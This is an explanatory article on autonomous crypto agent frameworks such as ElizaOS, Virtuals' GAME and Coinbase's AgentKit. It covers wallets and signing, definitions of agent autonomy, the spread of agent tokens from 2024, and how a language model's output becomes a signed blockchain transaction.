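# How autonomous crypto agent frameworks are in practice

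## What is a crypto agent, and in what senses can it be autonomous?

A crypto agent is software in which a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses actions and can send or propose transactions on a blockchain. Crypto agents trade tokens, move savings between lending services and pay other software for data or computing time. Developers often start from an agent framework, a toolkit that supplies the code connecting the model to the funds. Examples include ElizaOS, GAME from Virtuals Protocol and Coinbase's AgentKit. An agent's operator is the person or company that runs it and can change or stop it. Its user is the person whose money it handles. Sometimes one person is both, but a user who puts funds into somebody else's agent depends on an operator they may never have met.

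Vendors and researchers describe many of these agents as autonomous, which may mean that the software picks the trade, that it pays without waiting for a person to confirm, or that nobody can interfere with it. An agent can have any of these properties without the others. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how blockchain payments work.

### Keys, wallets and transactions

A blockchain is a ledger shared by many computers, which keep it in agreement by following the same rules, so no bank has to maintain it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points to two features that matter when software makes the payments: transfers are irreversible, and anyone can create an account and move funds without registering or proving who they are. The details below are for Ethereum, since much agent software runs on it or on networks built on top of it.

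An ordinary Ethereum account begins with a private key, a random secret of 64 hexadecimal characters. One calculation turns the private key into a public key, and a second turns the public key into an address, which works like an account number. Nobody can reverse these steps to get the private key from the address. The coins never leave the ledger. *Ethereum accounts*, a page of the network's developer documentation, states, "You never really hold cryptocurrency, you hold private keys". Whoever can use the key therefore has custody of the coins. A wallet is an application for using an account, and the key may be kept by a company for its customers or by the user alone. An agent that "has a wallet" is a program that can obtain signatures from some key, wherever that key is stored.

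Signing means using the private key to authorise one transaction. The transaction includes the recipient's address, the amount, a serial number that prevents anyone from replaying it, a maximum fee and, optionally, data for a program to read. Software broadcasts the signed transaction to the network, where it waits in a pool until a validator, one of the computers that assemble the ledger, includes it in a block. Some time later the block becomes final, after which altering it would take an attack on the whole network costing many billions of dollars, according to *Transactions*, another page of the documentation. An agent's operator therefore cannot reverse a mistaken payment, though they can prevent further ones.

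*Ethereum accounts* says that anyone with the private key controls an account, which is more accurate than the description in *Transactions* of an ordinary account as one that a human manages. The network checks a transaction's signature but doesn't identify the signer, so a script with access to the key passes the same check as a person. The ledger therefore doesn't reliably show whether a human or a program chose a given payment, which complicates any attempt to count agents from blockchain data.

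Many wallets ask for approval, a person's confirmation of a single transaction before the wallet signs it. Approval protects users only to the extent that they understand what is on the screen, and a transaction's data field is a string of hexadecimal code. Confirming that string without reading it is called "blind signing". A newer standard lets wallets translate the code into a readable sentence, such as an offer to swap 1,000 units of one token for at least 0.25 units of another.

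Every transaction also requires a fee. Ethereum measures computation in units of gas and charges a price per unit in its own currency, ether. In an example from *Gas and fees*, a plain transfer uses 21,000 units at 12 gwei each (a gwei is a billionth of an ether), so the sender pays 252,000 gwei, or 0.000252 ether. Running a program on the chain uses more gas. The network keeps the fee even when a transaction fails partway through, so an agent that keeps retrying a broken trade loses money on each attempt. An agent with no ether in its account cannot move its other tokens unless someone else pays for the gas.

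### Stablecoins, smart contracts and decentralised finance

Ether and bitcoin swing in price, which makes them awkward for paying bills. Stablecoins are privately issued tokens designed to keep a constant value against something else, nearly always the US dollar. *The impact of stablecoins on the international monetary and financial system* (Aldasoro, Frost and Ito, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) paper, puts their total value at over $300 billion, about 98% of it in dollar tokens. The two largest are USDT, issued by Tether, and USDC, which Circle and Coinbase launched in 2018. The issuer promises to redeem each token at face value and holds reserves to back that promise, but the market price can still fall. USDC traded below a dollar in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed while holding part of USDC's reserves.

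A smart contract is a program stored at its own address on the blockchain. It has no private key, and its code alone determines what happens to the tokens it holds. It runs only when a transaction calls it, directly or through other contracts, and someone has to sign that transaction. A rule such as "sell if the price drops below 90" therefore needs a program outside the blockchain, with access to a key, to watch the price and send the instruction. Traders ran such programs long before language models could do the job.

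Decentralised finance, or DeFi, consists of financial services built from smart contracts. BIS's *The financial stability risks of decentralised finance* lists exchanges, lending, derivatives, early forms of insurance and asset management among them. *Decentralised Finance (DeFi)*, by the think tank Eurofi, estimates that users had roughly $95–100 billion locked in these services in March 2026, around 4% of the value of all crypto assets. It adds that public authorities consider many of the platforms fairly centralised in practice. DeFi suits agents because every service takes the same kind of input, so a program that can sign transactions can deposit, borrow or trade without applying for an account.

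### How a language model comes to act

A language model on its own produces text, and it becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop. The program first gathers the operator's standing instructions, the user's goal and perhaps some account balances and market prices. It passes this context to the model with a list of tools, such as one that reads a balance and one that sends a payment, and a short description of each. The model returns text that names a tool and fills in its inputs. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, until the model gives a final answer or the program reaches a preset stopping point. Many developers now connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard.

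Allen and colleagues relate this kind of decision-making software to the sense-think-act cycle of robotics. The program's output ends the "think" stage, and a separate component does the acting. In a crypto agent, most of the safeguards can go between these two stages, because a model's decision to pay is only text until other code turns it into a signed transaction. They also note that trust can fail at any step. The program may not reflect what the user wanted, it may be running on inputs other than the ones the user expects, and the output may not come from that program and those inputs.

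Older trading bots had a narrower version of these problems. In *Toward Web 4.0*, a survey of agents on blockchains, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the development from fixed scripts, through machine-learning tools with a person in the loop, to agents built on language models. They observe that each step widened the range of behaviour and made it harder to verify. An engineer can check a script against its specification, but no current method does this for a large language model, which is one reason limits on an agent usually have to come from outside the model.

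### A definition and a scale

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a study of the security of agents that trade and pay, give a definition that is strict enough to test products against. (SoK, for "systematisation of knowledge", is a stock title for surveys in computer security.) An autonomous financial agent, on their account, runs on one or more language models and meets four conditions:

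1. It keeps a persistent state that includes assets and means of payment, such as a wallet, an account or a delegated payment credential.
2. It plans and carries out financial transactions independently.
3. It needs no human approval for each transaction.
4. It deals with outside systems, among them blockchains, exchanges, payment networks and other agents.

The definition of an autonomous financial agent excludes co-pilots, which prepare a trade and then ask a person to confirm it; programmatic traders, which follow fixed rules; and advisory agents, which are chatbots that discuss investments but cannot execute a transaction. A crypto agent in the general sense may well be a co-pilot, since it only has to propose transactions, so a figure for "crypto agents" can be much larger than one for autonomous financial agents. The definition also covers agents outside crypto, such as one that pays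 from a conventional stored-value account. None of its four conditions concerns who can shut the agent down or whether anyone else can use its key.

Xia and colleagues use a three-step scale of autonomy. Assistive agents, such as the co-pilot HeyElsa, analyse data and make recommendations. Semi-autonomous agents, such as the DeFi agent Maiga, execute transactions within bounded permissions. Fully autonomous agents plan and act independently, managing their own funds and signing without human approval. Their example is Billy Bets, which places sports bets around the clock with no human intervention. Outsiders can do little to check these classifications in code. Xia and colleagues found public GitHub repositories for only three of the 20 projects they surveyed, and HeyElsa, Maiga and Billy Bets are not among them.

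The steps are not sharply separated. A co-pilot that drafts a transaction for a person to confirm does more than recommend and less than execute. Mao and colleagues split the middle of the range into two levels. At the lower level, agents carry out pre-approved types of transaction and people approve the exceptions. At the higher level, agents execute broadly within a policy and people review periodically. Even at their top level, people still set goals and constraints. Full autonomy in this literature can therefore include a spending limit, and it means little more than execution autonomy, which is the ability to carry out transactions without approval of each one.

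Writers on AI agents in general often set a higher bar for autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, includes the view of Jovanović and Campbell (2025) that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Billy Bets would be a counterexample if the crypto and general AI literatures meant the same thing by autonomy. Part of the difference comes from measuring different properties. According to the compendium, most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which test what a system can do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. They grade it by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. (Their "operator" is a user doing the work, not the party that runs the agent.) Their approach fits crypto agents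 better, because switching off a confirmation prompt turns the user from an approver into an observer without making the software more capable.

### Choosing, signing and stopping

Each of these scales rates an agent on a single dimension, but "autonomous" covers three separate questions: who chooses the action, who can sign, and who can stop the agent.

How much the model chooses depends on how much the user leaves open. A separate survey, also titled *SoK* (2025), sorts blockchain agents by the input they take: a question to answer, an instruction to follow or a goal to achieve. If a user types "send 20 USDC to this address", the user has chosen the payment and the model only translates the request into a transaction. If the user asks for the best return on some savings, the model picks the steps. The survey calls such goal-directed agents largely experimental, as of September 2025. Even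 then, the operator writes the instructions, and the model chooses from tools the operator has listed.

Signing power belongs to whoever can use the key, and several parties can have it at once. Mao and colleagues distinguish agents that control a private key directly from those with delegated signing authority. Delegation usually comes with conditions, which Xia and colleagues express as a permission policy,

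P : A × T × S → {allow, deny},

a function that takes an agent from the set A, a transaction from T and the current state of the blockchain from S, and returns a verdict. The state matters because a limit can run out: a policy that allows a payment of 50 dollars in the morning may deny an identical one in the afternoon, once the agent has spent its daily allowance.

People can stop an agent by switching off its server, withdrawing its permission to sign or moving the money out of its reach. Allen and colleagues count "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of joining AI to crypto, and leave open which of these threats are realistic. Owning a wallet does not make an agent unstoppable, because a wallet does not keep the agent's software running. Xia and colleagues classify agents by trust model separately from autonomy. In one of these models, "custodial", users rely on a trusted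 operator to run the agent.

A small example shows how the three answers can differ. ForkLog reports that Coinbase's Eric Reppel and Josh Nickerson promoted the company's wallets for agents with the case of an assistant that finds a better return at three in the morning and immediately moves the funds, under permissions and limits the user set beforehand. Suppose the user has 5,000 USDC in one lending service and lets the agent move up to 2,000 at a time, only between that service and one other. During the night, the second service's rate rises half a percentage point above the first's. Moving 2,000 USDC would earn an extra 10 dollars a year, or under three cents a day, so the model has to estimate whether the difference will last long enough to cover the gas fee. It decides to move the money. A wallet company's signing service checks the request against the limits and signs it, and the user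 finds out in the morning.

The table gives the answers for this agent and for three altered versions of it.

| Version of the night-time agent | Who chooses the action? | Who can sign? | Who can stop it? | Autonomous under Mao and colleagues' definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | The model, among moves the user allowed | The signing service, within the limits | User, operator or wallet company | Yes |
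| With a phone prompt before each move | The model proposes, the user decides | The signing service, after the user's approval | User, operator or wallet company | No, a co-pilot |
| With a fixed rule ("move if the gap exceeds half a point") in place of the model | Whoever wrote the rule | The signing service, within the limits | User, operator or wallet company | No, a programmatic trader |
| With the private key on the operator's server and no limits | The model, among all its tools | Anyone who can reach the key, including the operator | The operator; the user only by getting the money out first, if they also have the key | Yes |

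The version with the key on the operator's server would rank as fully autonomous on Xia and colleagues' scale, above the agent that works within limits, even though the operator could empty the account at any moment.

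## How did the toolkits spread from 2024 onward?

Three of the best-known toolkits for crypto agents reached the public within a few weeks in autumn 2024. Virtuals Protocol, which started as a gaming guild, began issuing agent tokens in October. The investment group ai16z popularised Eliza, the code that became ElizaOS, in October and November. Coinbase, the US crypto exchange, announced AgentKit on 8 November. Two of the three projects also sold the public a token. Before these toolkits, a developer who wanted a language model to choose trades had to write most of the connecting code.

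### Virtuals Protocol and the agent token

Jansen Teng and Weekee Tiew founded Virtuals, which grew out of PathDAO, a gaming guild established in 2021. Collective Shift's *Virtuals Protocol* dates the switch to AI agents to January 2024 and reports $16 million in seed funding led by DeFiance Capital and Beam. The project's token, VIRTUAL, has a fixed supply of one billion and, according to Forkast's *Virtuals Protocol*, no allocation for venture capital or the team. Both accounts could be right if the investors backed the guild before the switch, but the date of the funding round is unclear.

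The first "Initial Agent Offering" took place in October 2024 on Base, a network that Coinbase developed on top of Ethereum, according to the blockchain infrastructure company QuickNode. The research firm Four Pillars explains that Virtuals issued one billion tokens for each new agent and paired them with VIRTUAL. A developer therefore had a market in the agent's token from the first day, without finding a venture investor or persuading an exchange to list it.

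The first sales go through a bonding curve, a smart contract whose formula raises the price as it sells more tokens. On a simplified curve, the price might start at 0.01 VIRTUAL per token and rise by 0.01 with every million tokens sold. The first million tokens would then cost 15,000 VIRTUAL, at an average price of 0.015, and the tenth million would cost 105,000. Someone who bought the first million and sold them back after the tenth million had sold would receive 105,000 VIRTUAL, seven times what they paid, and the difference would come from later buyers. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026), a study of agents that invest in DeFi, reports that trading moves to Uniswap, an exchange made of smart contracts, once the token's total value passes a threshold.

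This design rewards speed, and bots were faster than people. Four Pillars describes bots buying the initial supply as soon as a token appeared, then selling it to people who arrived later. The pools were also so small just after a launch that an ordinary purchase raised the price as it went through, a cost traders call slippage.

Virtuals offered developers GAME, a decision-making engine that divides a goal among specialised modules. It also gave each agent a unique token on Base that served as its identity and its wallet address. The agent had a separate, tradable token. Four Pillars says holders of this token could vote on the agent's development and upgrades, and that the agent's revenue would be used to periodically buy back and destroy tokens, which should raise the value of the rest. Neither right lets holders sign for the agent's wallet.

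### ai16z and Eliza

Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates Eliza's code repository to 9 July 2024, about three months before the appearance of ai16z, the investment group that made Eliza famous. Shaw Walters, the founder of Eliza Labs, led the Eliza project. The group was a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), which pools money and lets its token holders vote on decisions. Its name was a joke about a16z, the usual abbreviation for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its flagship was a trading agent that ran on the Eliza code. Yu and colleagues record that the group raised its capital through a publicly traded token, also called ai16z, on the Solana blockchain.

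The toolkits attracted other developers because the code was free and already connected a model to social media and blockchains. In *Eliza*, a technical paper from January 2025, Gao, Walters and colleagues compare their framework with three general toolkits, LangGraph, AutoGPT and CAMEL, and find that only Eliza supports "web3", the industry's word for blockchain applications. A developer describes the agent's personality, knowledge and style in a text file, picks a model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and adds plug-ins for the services the agent needs. The plug-ins covered Discord, Telegram and Twitter as well as Ethereum, Solana and many smaller chains. The framework is written in TypeScript, a common language for websites, because most blockchain developers already knew it.

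One of the Eliza team's stated design principles is "Roughness is better". With few engineers, they preferred a simple, slightly incomplete system to a comprehensive one that would be hard to maintain. That choice is reasonable for a chatbot but riskier for software that moves money. The team's claim to lead the field should also be discounted somewhat. They asked more than 50 AI researchers and senior blockchain developers to score Eliza against rivals such as RIG, ZerePy and GAME, and Eliza came out ahead on the main indicators. The scores were subjective and the team collected them about its own product, although one co-author worked for Heurist, the company behind one of the rivals.

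By the time of Yu and colleagues' study, which covers October 2024 to November 2025, Eliza had a registry of more than 90 plug-ins, and an agent could send transactions only if its developer had installed a plug-in for that purpose. Many Eliza agents were therefore chatbots with a social media account, so the framework's popularity is weak evidence of autonomous finance.

### Coinbase AgentKit

Coinbase offered the same developers a toolkit built around crypto wallets. *Introducing AgentKit* (2024) describes a toolkit that works with models from several companies and lets them transfer, swap and issue tokens and call smart contracts. AgentKit connected to LangChain, a popular general toolkit for building AI agents, and came with a template on Replit, a service for writing code in a browser. Coinbase promised that a developer could have an agent running in less than five minutes.

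The AgentKit announcement describes less autonomy than its slogan, "Every AI Agent Deserves a Wallet", suggests. It lists transfers and swaps as features, but presents agents that trade on market conditions or deploy smart contracts without human intervention as future possibilities. In 2024, AgentKit let developers connect a model to Coinbase's existing wallet services, and developers decided how much the model could do with them.

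AgentKit had no token. Coinbase funded it from its established business, as part of its Developer Platform, and could expect to benefit if agents brought more activity to its wallets and to Base. AgentKit also had a smaller following at first, with 240 GitHub stars (the site's equivalent of bookmarks) in late January 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms.

The toolkits competed less than the dates suggest. Gao and colleagues list a suite of Coinbase plug-ins for trading, payments and token issuance among Eliza's features, and Coinbase names Eliza as one of the frameworks that work with AgentKit. A single agent could take its personality and social media connections from Eliza and its wallet functions from Coinbase, and have a token on a third platform.

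### Why the projects issued tokens

The simplest reason the toolkits spread was money. Token sales gave ai16z a treasury to trade with and let creators of small agents on Virtuals raise funds without approval from a bank or venture firm. Virtuals had a further incentive because buyers needed its own currency, VIRTUAL, to purchase an agent's token, so each popular launch increased demand for it. Users also paid fees in VIRTUAL to interact with agents, and Collective Shift says the project used this revenue to buy back and destroy VIRTUAL tokens.

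The official argument was that early backers would co-own an agent and share the revenue it earned if it proved useful. Four Pillars, which sets out that argument, also acknowledges that buyers could speculate on how much attention an agent would attract, even if they didn't care about owning part of it. Speculation didn't require the agent to earn anything. AIXBT, an agent launched through Virtuals that publishes trading suggestions on social media, had 421,080 token holders at the end of November 2025 and, by Yu and colleagues' count, $3,393 under management.

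Rising token prices attracted developers, who could launch an agent cheaply and without anyone's permission, and each new agent attracted traders by giving them something else to buy. Yu and colleagues found that for nearly all the agents they examined, the treasury's value peaked after the token's price, often days or weeks later. Buyers were paying for the idea of an AI investor before it had much money to invest. Two of the study's three authors work at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, so they had no obvious reason to make the sector look bad.

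Truth Terminal, the chatbot associated with the GOAT coin, benefited from the same enthusiasm and also received private money from Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the firm that ai16z was named after. The combined value of agent tokens peaked in January 2025 and had fallen by 88% to 99% by the middle of the year.

### 2025: a new name and a turn to payments

The ai16z project changed its name to ElizaOS at the top of the market. The crypto news outlet Unchained reported that Walters told members about the change on the project's Discord server and presented it as part of an expansion. His spokesperson declined to discuss whether Andreessen Horowitz had asked for it. The Block's *Eliza Labs migrating from 'experimental' ai16z token to elizaOS* later reported that the firm had asked for it because people were confusing the two names. The token kept its old ticker for most of the year, until Eliza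 Labs opened a portal where holders could exchange it for a new token, elizaOS.

After prices had fallen, Eliza's developers told Yu and colleagues that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight and specialist information. By then they were aiming to build a marketplace where people contribute what they know and agents turn it into advice. The Virtuals team likewise credited the success of its better agents to founders who understood trading and were willing to use their real names.

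Coinbase had meanwhile begun trying to attract developers outside crypto. On 11 March 2025, the day OpenAI released its Agents SDK, a toolkit for building general-purpose agents, Coinbase (2025) announced that AgentKit already supported it. A developer needed only an account key from each company to add payments to an OpenAI agent. Later that year Coinbase introduced x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web requests with stablecoins. Earlier toolkits had mostly let agents trade tokens, but x402 let them buy things any program might need, such as data or computing time, without first having an account with the seller.

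Virtuals moved in a similar direction with its Agent Commerce Protocol, a standard way for agents to find and pay for one another's services. A smart contract holds the payment in escrow while the work is under way. Trading, which had drawn the first users, became one of several uses for an agent's wallet.

### 2026: wallets for agents that already exist

An agent framework is of little use to someone who already has an agent and only wants it to be able to pay. By 2026 many people were in that position, since general assistants and coding agents had become common, and wallet companies began selling them a finished product. Coinbase launched Agentic Wallets on 11 February 2026. These are the wallets that its staff promoted with the example of an assistant moving savings at three in the morning. Financial IT's *Coinbase Unveils ‘Agentic Wallets’ to Power Autonomous AI Agents* lists the uses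 that Coinbase had in mind:

- moving funds between DeFi services as yields change;
- paying for computing, storage and data without human oversight;
- earning money from the agent's own output;
- acting on several blockchains at once.

The wallets include automatic screening that should block high-risk transactions. With AgentKit, developers could add custom actions and choose a wallet provider. The newer product comes with more of these decisions already made, including some about safety, which matters for people who would not know how to make them.

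Other companies followed within months. MoonPay, a crypto payments company, released an open wallet standard in March, and in June MetaMask, which makes one of the most widely used Ethereum wallets, introduced its Agent Wallet. Coinbase added another product, Coinbase for Agents, the same month. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also announced a preview of payment features for agents on its Bedrock AgentCore service. It developed the features with Coinbase and the payments company Stripe.

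Developers now have more options. The developer guide for Base, for example, offers AgentKit as one path and OpenClaw as another. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people install on their own computers. It wasn't designed mainly for crypto, but it can act on a blockchain once its owner adds the right plug-ins. In 2024, developers chose a crypto framework to build an agent with, but those starting in 2026 were often choosing a wallet to attach to an existing agent.

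### Which of the first toolkits are still maintained?

ElizaOS has lost its token but still has its code. On 20 April 2026 an investor from Spain filed a proposed class action in a New York federal court against Eliza Labs, Walters, the DAO and another named individual. ClaimDepot's *ai16z class action alleges founders faked ai agent* summarises the complaint, which covers everyone who bought the token from 24 October 2024 to the day of filing and alleges that the founders engineered a fraud. The parties settled before any court ruled on the allegation. The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026) reports that Walters said in August that the team had handed over its remaining treasury and available funds, that the foundation was closing, and that he would not support or launch another token linked to Eliza.

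Software does not depend on a token in the same way. Eliza's licence allows anyone to use and change the code, and the developers had published a stable version in May 2026, three months before Walters' statement (NewReleases, *github elizaOS/eliza v2.0.3*). The highlights in its release notes cover testing, coding tools and a hosted cloud service, but not trading.

The project's description of itself has moved the same way. In March 2026, elizaOS's introductory page on GitHub recommended the framework for chatbots, business automation and game characters. It did not mention blockchains or wallets, and "Web3" appeared only in the title of the 2025 paper. An apparently later version, in a third party's copy of the repository from August 2026, presents elizaOS as an "agentic operating system" and a personal assistant for web, desktop and phone. That version lists wallets alongside calendars,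 reminders and health, and specifies "approval boundaries" for wallet operations. It describes the framework most closely associated with autonomous trading agents as a general assistant, with crypto as one feature. It is not yet clear whether development will keep its pace without the treasury.

AgentKit is still available, but the signs of recent work on it are less clear. Snyk's *@coinbase/agentkit*, a package-monitoring page, dates version 0.10.4 to December 2025 and lists no known security problems. Coinbase still had the documentation online in June 2026 and the product page in July, though a product page can stay up long after development stops, so it is weaker evidence than a dated release. That page, *AgentKit*, now leads with "autonomous payments", whereas the 2024 announcement led with the range of things an agent could do on a blockchain. Given Coinbase's newer wallet products,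 AgentKit looks more like a component for developers who want control over the details than the centre of the company's plans for agents.

Of the three early projects, Virtuals has changed its purpose least, and it is the only one that still depends on people wanting to buy tokens named after agents. Forkast's page, live on 6 October 2026, describes a platform where users create, co-own and make money from agents with the VIRTUAL token, much as they did two years earlier. Coin Bureau's *Virtuals Protocol Review 2025*, updated the same week, also presents tokenisation as the way an AI project becomes an asset that earns revenue. Both are outsiders' descriptions, and they are better evidence that the platform is operating than of how much its agents do.

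## How does a language model's output become a transaction?

ElizaOS, AgentKit and GAME all rely on ordinary code to turn a language model's text into a signed transaction. They differ in how much of the surrounding program they supply. ElizaOS is a complete agent that listens for messages and answers them. AgentKit provides wallet functions and leaves the rest to another toolkit. GAME provides the planning, and the developer writes or installs the code for the agent's actions.

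### ElizaOS: Providers, Actions and Evaluators

An ElizaOS agent runs each message it receives, on Discord or Telegram for example, through a fixed sequence. According to elizaOS's *Message Processing Flow*, the sequence starts with checks that don't involve the model. The program skips messages that the agent itself sent and saves the others to memory. If someone has muted the agent, the program ignores any message that doesn't mention the agent by name. Some of the remaining messages go straight to the response stage, and for the others the program first uses the model to determine whether the agent should respond.

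The program then collects context for the main prompt from components called Providers, which supply wallet balances, prices and the conversation history. On Solana, the wallet Provider writes a short summary of the portfolio's total value, the balance of each token, the price of SOL (the network's own currency) and the time of the last update. The balances can be out of date because, in the code that elizaOS publishes, even a request for fresh data returns the stored figures until they are two minutes old. A model that plans a second trade right after its first may therefore use the balance from before the first trade.

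Along with this context, the model gets a list of Actions. An Action is a function with a name and a description, plus alternative names and sample conversations that help the model recognise when to use it. elizaOS's *Action Catalog* (2026) counted 147 Actions in April, 139 of them with a function that checks whether the Action is available. The model's reply must include a "thought" and the names of the Actions it has selected. According to elizaOS, the program asks again, up to three times, if either is missing, and drops the reply if a newer message has arrived in the same conversation. If the reply contains only text, the program sends it directly to the user. Otherwise, it runs the selected Actions.

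Evaluators run last, after the Actions. They extract facts from the conversation, track progress towards goals and update the agent's long-term memory. An Evaluator that detects a problem with a payment can therefore record the problem but can't prevent the payment.

This sequence doesn't require a wallet. The core package contains the message loop, the memory system and the rules for connecting plug-ins. Trading comes entirely from the optional plug-ins that Yu and colleagues describe. One swaps and transfers tokens on Solana, and another trades on an exchange called Hyperliquid. The configuration in elizaOS's *Examples* loads the Solana plug-in only if the developer has entered a private key.

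An ElizaOS agent without such a plug-in cannot trade. Many of the framework's Actions have nothing to do with finance. For example, the largest package in the April catalogue had 29 Actions for a game, and two music packages had eight each. Outsiders usually can't tell which agents have a trading plug-in, because developers don't have to publish their configuration.

### One swap, from message to confirmation

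Suppose a developer has installed the Solana plug-in and a user types "swap 1 SOL for USDC". elizaOS's *Developer Guide* contains code for most of the steps that follow. The code is an outline, since the swap function refers to a service object that it never creates, but the steps are in the same order as in the shorter account in elizaOS's *DeFi Operations Flow*. The table shows what the model decides, what ordinary code decides and where a developer could add an approval.

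| Step | Who or what decides? | Could an approval go here? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The program receives the message and Providers add wallet data | Ordinary code | Too early, as there is no proposal yet |
| 2. The agent selects the swap Action | The model | Possible, but there is no amount to check |
| 3. The agent extracts the details: SOL, 1, USDC, 1% slippage | The model | Yes; the user could check what the model understood |
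| 4. The plug-in finds USDC's address and requests a price | Ordinary code | Yes; the user could also see the expected proceeds |
| 5. An outside service, Jupiter, builds the transaction | Jupiter's code | Yes; the user could check the exact transaction, if the wallet displays it legibly |
| 6. The plug-in signs | Ordinary code | Yes; this is the last opportunity |
| 7. The plug-in sends the transaction and waits for confirmation | Ordinary code | No |
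| 8. The agent reports the result and Evaluators update memory | Ordinary code for the report; the model may help with memory | No |

The model's most important work is in step 3, where the swap function calls it a second time to fill in a template with the input token, the amount, the output token and the slippage, which is how far the price may move against the user before the trade fails. The user didn't mention slippage, so the template's default of 1% applies. The code shown uses the model's answers without checking them against the original message. The template also includes recent messages, so an earlier one could affect the result. It accepts "all" as an amount, so a misreading could be expensive.

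In step 4, code turns these answers into something an exchange can use. Anyone can issue a token and call it USDC, so the guide's code looks up common symbols in a table of fixed addresses and stops with an error if the symbol isn't listed. Jupiter, which compares routes across Solana's exchanges, takes amounts in lamports (billionths of a SOL). The plug-in converts the 1% slippage tolerance to 100 basis points (hundredths of a percent). At that tolerance, a trade quoted at 150 USDC for 1 SOL should fail if it would return less than 148.50 USDC.

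The plug-in then sends the quote and the wallet's public address to Jupiter, which returns a transaction that needs only a signature. The plug-in signs it with a private key that it loaded when the agent started. The published function does not check that Jupiter's transaction matches the quote, so the user relies on Jupiter as well as on the model, the plug-in and the operator.

After signing the transaction, the plug-in has the network simulate it, which catches some failures before they cost anything. The plug-in then broadcasts the transaction. Once the network confirms the swap, the plug-in fills in a standard sentence with the amounts and returns it to the user, along with the transaction's signature, which anyone can look up on the ledger. If the swap fails, the plug-in raises an error.

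In this example the user made nearly all the decisions by choosing both tokens and the amount, and the model translated their sentence into four values. An Action can leave more decisions to the model, and code can also override them. In the version of the Solana plug-in that Gao and colleagues described in January 2025, code calculated purchase amounts for different levels of conviction (none, low, medium and high). The sample swap Action also looked up a trust score for the proposed trade and stopped if the score was below a minimum. This can prevent a bad trade without involving a person, but its reliability depends on the score. The current guide's swap function doesn't include the check.

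### AgentKit: a wallet and a list of actions

AgentKit relies on a separate framework, such as LangChain, Eliza or Vercel's AI SDK, for the message loop, which runs the model and controls when it is called. According to Coinbase's *Architecture Explained*, a developer creates an AgentKit instance from a wallet provider, which manages the agent's address and signs transactions, and action providers, which supply the actions the agent can take. Each action has a name, such as "transfer", a schema listing the inputs it needs, and a method, which is the code that carries it out.

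An extension then converts the actions into tools for the developer's chosen framework. The model receives the tools' names and schemas and returns the name of a tool with its inputs. The method uses those inputs to prepare a transaction, and the wallet provider signs it. In ElizaOS's Solana plug-in, the model selects the swap in one call and gives the details in another. With AgentKit, it usually returns both in one call because the schema already lists the inputs.

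Developers limit what the model can do by choosing which actions to include. Coinbase's example includes four action providers, which cover its own developer services, non-fungible tokens, price data and basic wallet functions. With only the price data provider, the agent could look up the price of SOL but would have no tool for selling it. By default, an agent gets Coinbase's own wallet and the general wallet actions, according to Coinbase's description of the Python package. An AgentKit agent can therefore use a wallet from the start, while an ElizaOS agent needs a plug-in first.

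The separation also lets developers change how an agent signs without rewriting what it does. Coinbase lists hardware wallets and browser extensions among the alternatives to its own wallet. According to its documentation, WaaP, a wallet that was still in development, will give AgentKit agents two-party signing, and every existing transfer and swap action will work as before. The choice of wallet affects custody, meaning who can use the key, and can also affect whether a person approves each transaction. A hardware wallet normally requires its owner to press a button before it signs, so a developer can add approval to an AgentKit agent by choosing one.

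### GAME: a planner and its workers

GAME (Generative Autonomous Multimodal Entities) divides the model's decisions between two levels. Virtuals Protocol's *GAME Python SDK Library* calls the upper level the agent, or high-level planner. The developer gives the agent a goal and a description of its personality and surroundings, and the agent breaks the goal into tasks. It assigns each task to a worker, or low-level planner, which has its own description and a set of functions to choose from. A function can be any program, including one that sends a transaction. After running, the function returns a status, "done" or "failed", and a message that the planners can use to decide what to do next.

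Virtuals demonstrated the design in a game, where it makes more sense. Virtuals Protocol's *GAME* describes a Wild West town in Roblox, an online gaming platform, with ten AI characters. One of them is a raider called Ignacio Morales, whose goal is to cause chaos and rob the rich. The high-level planner produces his next task from his personality, the state of the game, his previous actions and his long-term memory. In a trading agent, balances and prices would replace the state of the game, and the next task might be "reduce our exposure to SOL".

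A trading agent built this way might have a research worker with functions for reading prices and a trading worker with functions for getting quotes and swapping tokens. If the planner decides that the portfolio holds too much SOL, it gives the trading worker a task, and the worker chooses the swap function and fills in 1 SOL and USDC. In the ElizaOS example, the same trade began with a person's exact instruction, whereas here the model chose the task, the worker, the function and the amount. If the planner makes a mistake, a worker that follows its task perfectly can still make a trade nobody wanted.

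Trading is optional in GAME, as it is in ElizaOS. Yu and colleagues found that GAME's trading functions came from community plug-ins and the developer's own code. In Virtuals Protocol's worked example for its TypeScript kit, the agent searches for, writes and replies to tweets. The functions for searching and posting include an input for the model's reasoning, which the program can log. A trading function could do the same, giving the operator a record of the model's stated reasons for each trade. This would help the operator find mistakes, although a model's stated reason isn't always what led to its choice.

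Developers who use GAME also depend on Virtuals for the model that makes the agent's decisions. They need an access key from the company and choose among the models it supports. The Python kit supported versions of Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen, with Llama 3.1 405B as the default. Developers who use ElizaOS arrange their own access to a model provider.

### Do the frameworks ask for approval by default?

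None of the three has a general approval step in its documented default path. ElizaOS's swap function goes directly from the quote to the signature. In the sample conversation for transfers, a user asks the agent to send 1 SOL to an address, and the agent answers, "I'll send 1 SOL to that address right away." The guide's security considerations include a maximum slippage of 5% and "User confirmation for high slippage", but the published swap function enforces neither. A developer who wants these protections should check that the installed version of the plug-in has them.

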